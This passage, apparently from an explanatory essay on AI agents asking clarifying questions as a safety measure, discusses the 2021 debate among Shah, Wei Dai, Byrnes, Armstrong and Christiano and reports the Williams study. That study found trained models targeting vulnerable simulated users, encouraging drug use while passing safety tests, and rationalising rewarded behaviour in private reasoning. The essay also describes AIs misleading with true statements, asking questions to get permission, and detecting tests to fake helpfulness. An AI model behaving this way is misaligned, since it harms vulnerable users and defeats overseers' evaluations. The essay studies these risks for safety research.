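Two of these responses can look like clarifying questions, but in this case they hid a failure. A test that recorded only when the agent asked could give it credit for them. Similar questions are useful in other situations. "Are you sure?" is an excellent question before an agent deletes someone's only photographs, and asking for more details before booking a flight is usually sensible.

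In another setting, users told the model about problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The researchers gave these users background details that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with vulnerable users and have a 13% chance of finding none.

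The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. This is some evidence against Shah's argument in the AI Impacts interview that people would probably notice deceptive AI before it could cause extinction. Researchers did catch these models, but they had designed the settings and knew what to look for.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. They also let the trained models reason in private, and found that the reasoning was heavily slanted towards justifying whatever had earned rewards. Reading an agent's reasoning may therefore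 not reveal why it asked a question.

These users were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately made some or all of them easy to exploit. They admit that another of their settings, in which users asked for advice about trying something harmful, was unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn manipulation from ordinary-looking feedback within a few rounds of training, but not how often real users would reward it. The researchers expect more powerful training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

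One defence is to prevent the agent from wording important questions itself. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the 2021 discussion, imagined an agent that does nothing by default and acts only if its plan is very little like causing destruction, upsetting its supervisor or similar things. If it can't find an acceptable plan, it can ask for help, but only by sending people a record of its internal activity, which they inspect with tools for interpreting AI systems. Today's developers could try a simpler version, in which the agent fills in a fixed form stating the action, what it can't undo and who might lose by it, though the agent could still leave something out.

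Armstrong doubts that Byrnes's agent would be safe, because an ordinary-looking action can have an extraordinary effect if an AI chooses it carefully enough. An AI might make a normal explanatory video whose colours hypnotise the particular person watching. A seemingly neutral question could have a similar effect. A reader suggested having a second AI argue against the first one's plan in front of a different human judge. If the two judges reached very different conclusions, people would at least know that something was wrong.

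Christiano suggests asking the agent what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it wants to change your mind, you can tell it to stop. If it lies, it has to keep its story consistent as you ask more questions, and that more blatant failure should be easier to detect. Armstrong replies that an AI can easily mislead people with true statements. An AI helping someone write a will could truthfully say that it was trying to help them do so as well as possible. Another participant describes a completely honest AI that gives too much weight to certain moral arguments. It could persuade its user of something false without wanting to manipulate anyone.

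People disagree widely about how dangerous persuasive AI is. Shah guessed, using what he called very fake numbers, that misaligned AI was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem. Wei Dai, who had raised the issue, thought the ratio was between 1 and 5. Their discussion included people using AI to persuade one another, and an agent that asks its own user honest questions would do little to prevent that.

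### Harmful users and people who disagree

An agent that is good at finding out what people want will also be good at finding out what harmful people want. It might even help them most, because a good assistant asks about details that someone without expertise wouldn't know to specify. This helps a person buying their first hiking boots, and it would also help someone planning an attack.

The agent could ask what a request is for, but a person with bad intentions can lie. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 people who make a certain request mean harm, and nine of those ten give an innocent explanation. Asking would expose one of them and require 9,990 innocent people to explain themselves. Asking could still be worthwhile if the possible harm is severe, but the agent would also need limits that apply no matter how the person answers.

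A wish can be worrying even when the person means no harm. Wei Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make them more faithful to a religion or cause, perhaps so faithful that they could never reconsider. If the AI asked whether the user really wanted this, the user would say yes. Shah thought it would be acceptable for the AI to help, perhaps after a warning, because he didn't expect many people to make their values permanent. Wei Dai thought many might, if it gained them status within their group. Asking the user more clarifying questions wouldn't settle this, because Shah and Wei Dai disagree about the effect on society.

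The standard assistance game also has only one person, while real decisions often affect several. Suppose Alice asks an agent to delete old files from a folder she shares with a colleague. Deleting them is worth 10 to Alice and −12 to the colleague. If the agent asks only Alice, it will delete them. If it asks both and weights them equally, the total is −2, so it will keep the files. If it gives Alice twice as much weight, the total is 2 × 10 − 12 = 8, so it will delete them. Questions can reveal what each person wants, but someone still has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

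The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. Wei Dai worried that AIs serving different people might merge for efficiency, which would force people to express their values in a form the merged system could use. Shah suggested the AIs could give each person points in proportion to their current resources, to spend on the decisions they cared about. That would make an agreement possible but preserve existing inequalities. Shah expected laws and social norms to help with some of these conflicts. Wei Dai was less optimistic, because governments had failed at the relatively easy task of stockpiling good masks before the COVID pandemic.

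### Whether companies would develop the skill anyway

Even if asking makes AI safer, extra research on it reduces risk only if companies wouldn't have done the same work themselves. They have good commercial reasons to do much of it. Customers don't want to pay for the wrong report or repeat their instructions, and several training methods in the literature are for customer service, coding or general-purpose assistants. As Williams and colleagues note, companies also get feedback from users for free, and training on it can increase both satisfaction and use.

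User feedback mostly reflects common events. Suppose users rate conversations from 0 to 10, and a safety question lowers the rating by 0.01 points on average but prevents one disaster per million conversations. Over a million conversations, the question loses 10,000 rating points, while the one user who avoids a disaster can add at most 10. An agent trained only on these ratings would learn not to ask. Companies also have to consider lawsuits and their reputations, so they won't rely on ratings alone. But they still have a much stronger incentive to prevent common mistakes than extremely rare ones.

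In the AI Impacts interview, Shah estimated, extremely roughly, a 90% chance that advanced AI wouldn't cause extinction by working against people, even without further efforts from those who focus on the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways first and researchers would fix the underlying problems. He gave unfairness in AI systems as an example of a problem that had attracted a lot of research once people noticed it. He also thought developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

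On that estimate, all extra safety work could reduce the risk by at most 10 percentage points, and work on asking could contribute only part of that. But the estimate is from 2019, and Shah said he would be far more pessimistic if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He also knew that others expected companies to patch the visible symptoms and release their systems again. If those people are right, independent research on the underlying problems is worth more.

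Some researchers already work on assistance as a safety problem. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and David Krueger among others, and its list of publications includes AssistanceZero and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Getting better at asking could also help indirectly. Carlsmith hopes that AIs that follow instructions about as reliably as current models could do a lot of useful alignment research. They would do it better if they checked what researchers meant before spending a week on the wrong experiment.

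Safety researchers can add most by studying what companies have less reason to test, such as whether an agent still asks honestly when honesty works against it. They could give an agent a task with a flaw that only the agent can see. The user would be likely to stop the task on hearing about the flaw in half the runs, and happy to continue in the other half. An agent that wants to help should mention the flaw at least as often when the user is likely to stop. If it mentions the flaw less often, it has learned to ask questions that get permission. The researchers would have to keep the agent from recognising the test, since an agent that only pretends to be helpful would have a strong reason to pass it.
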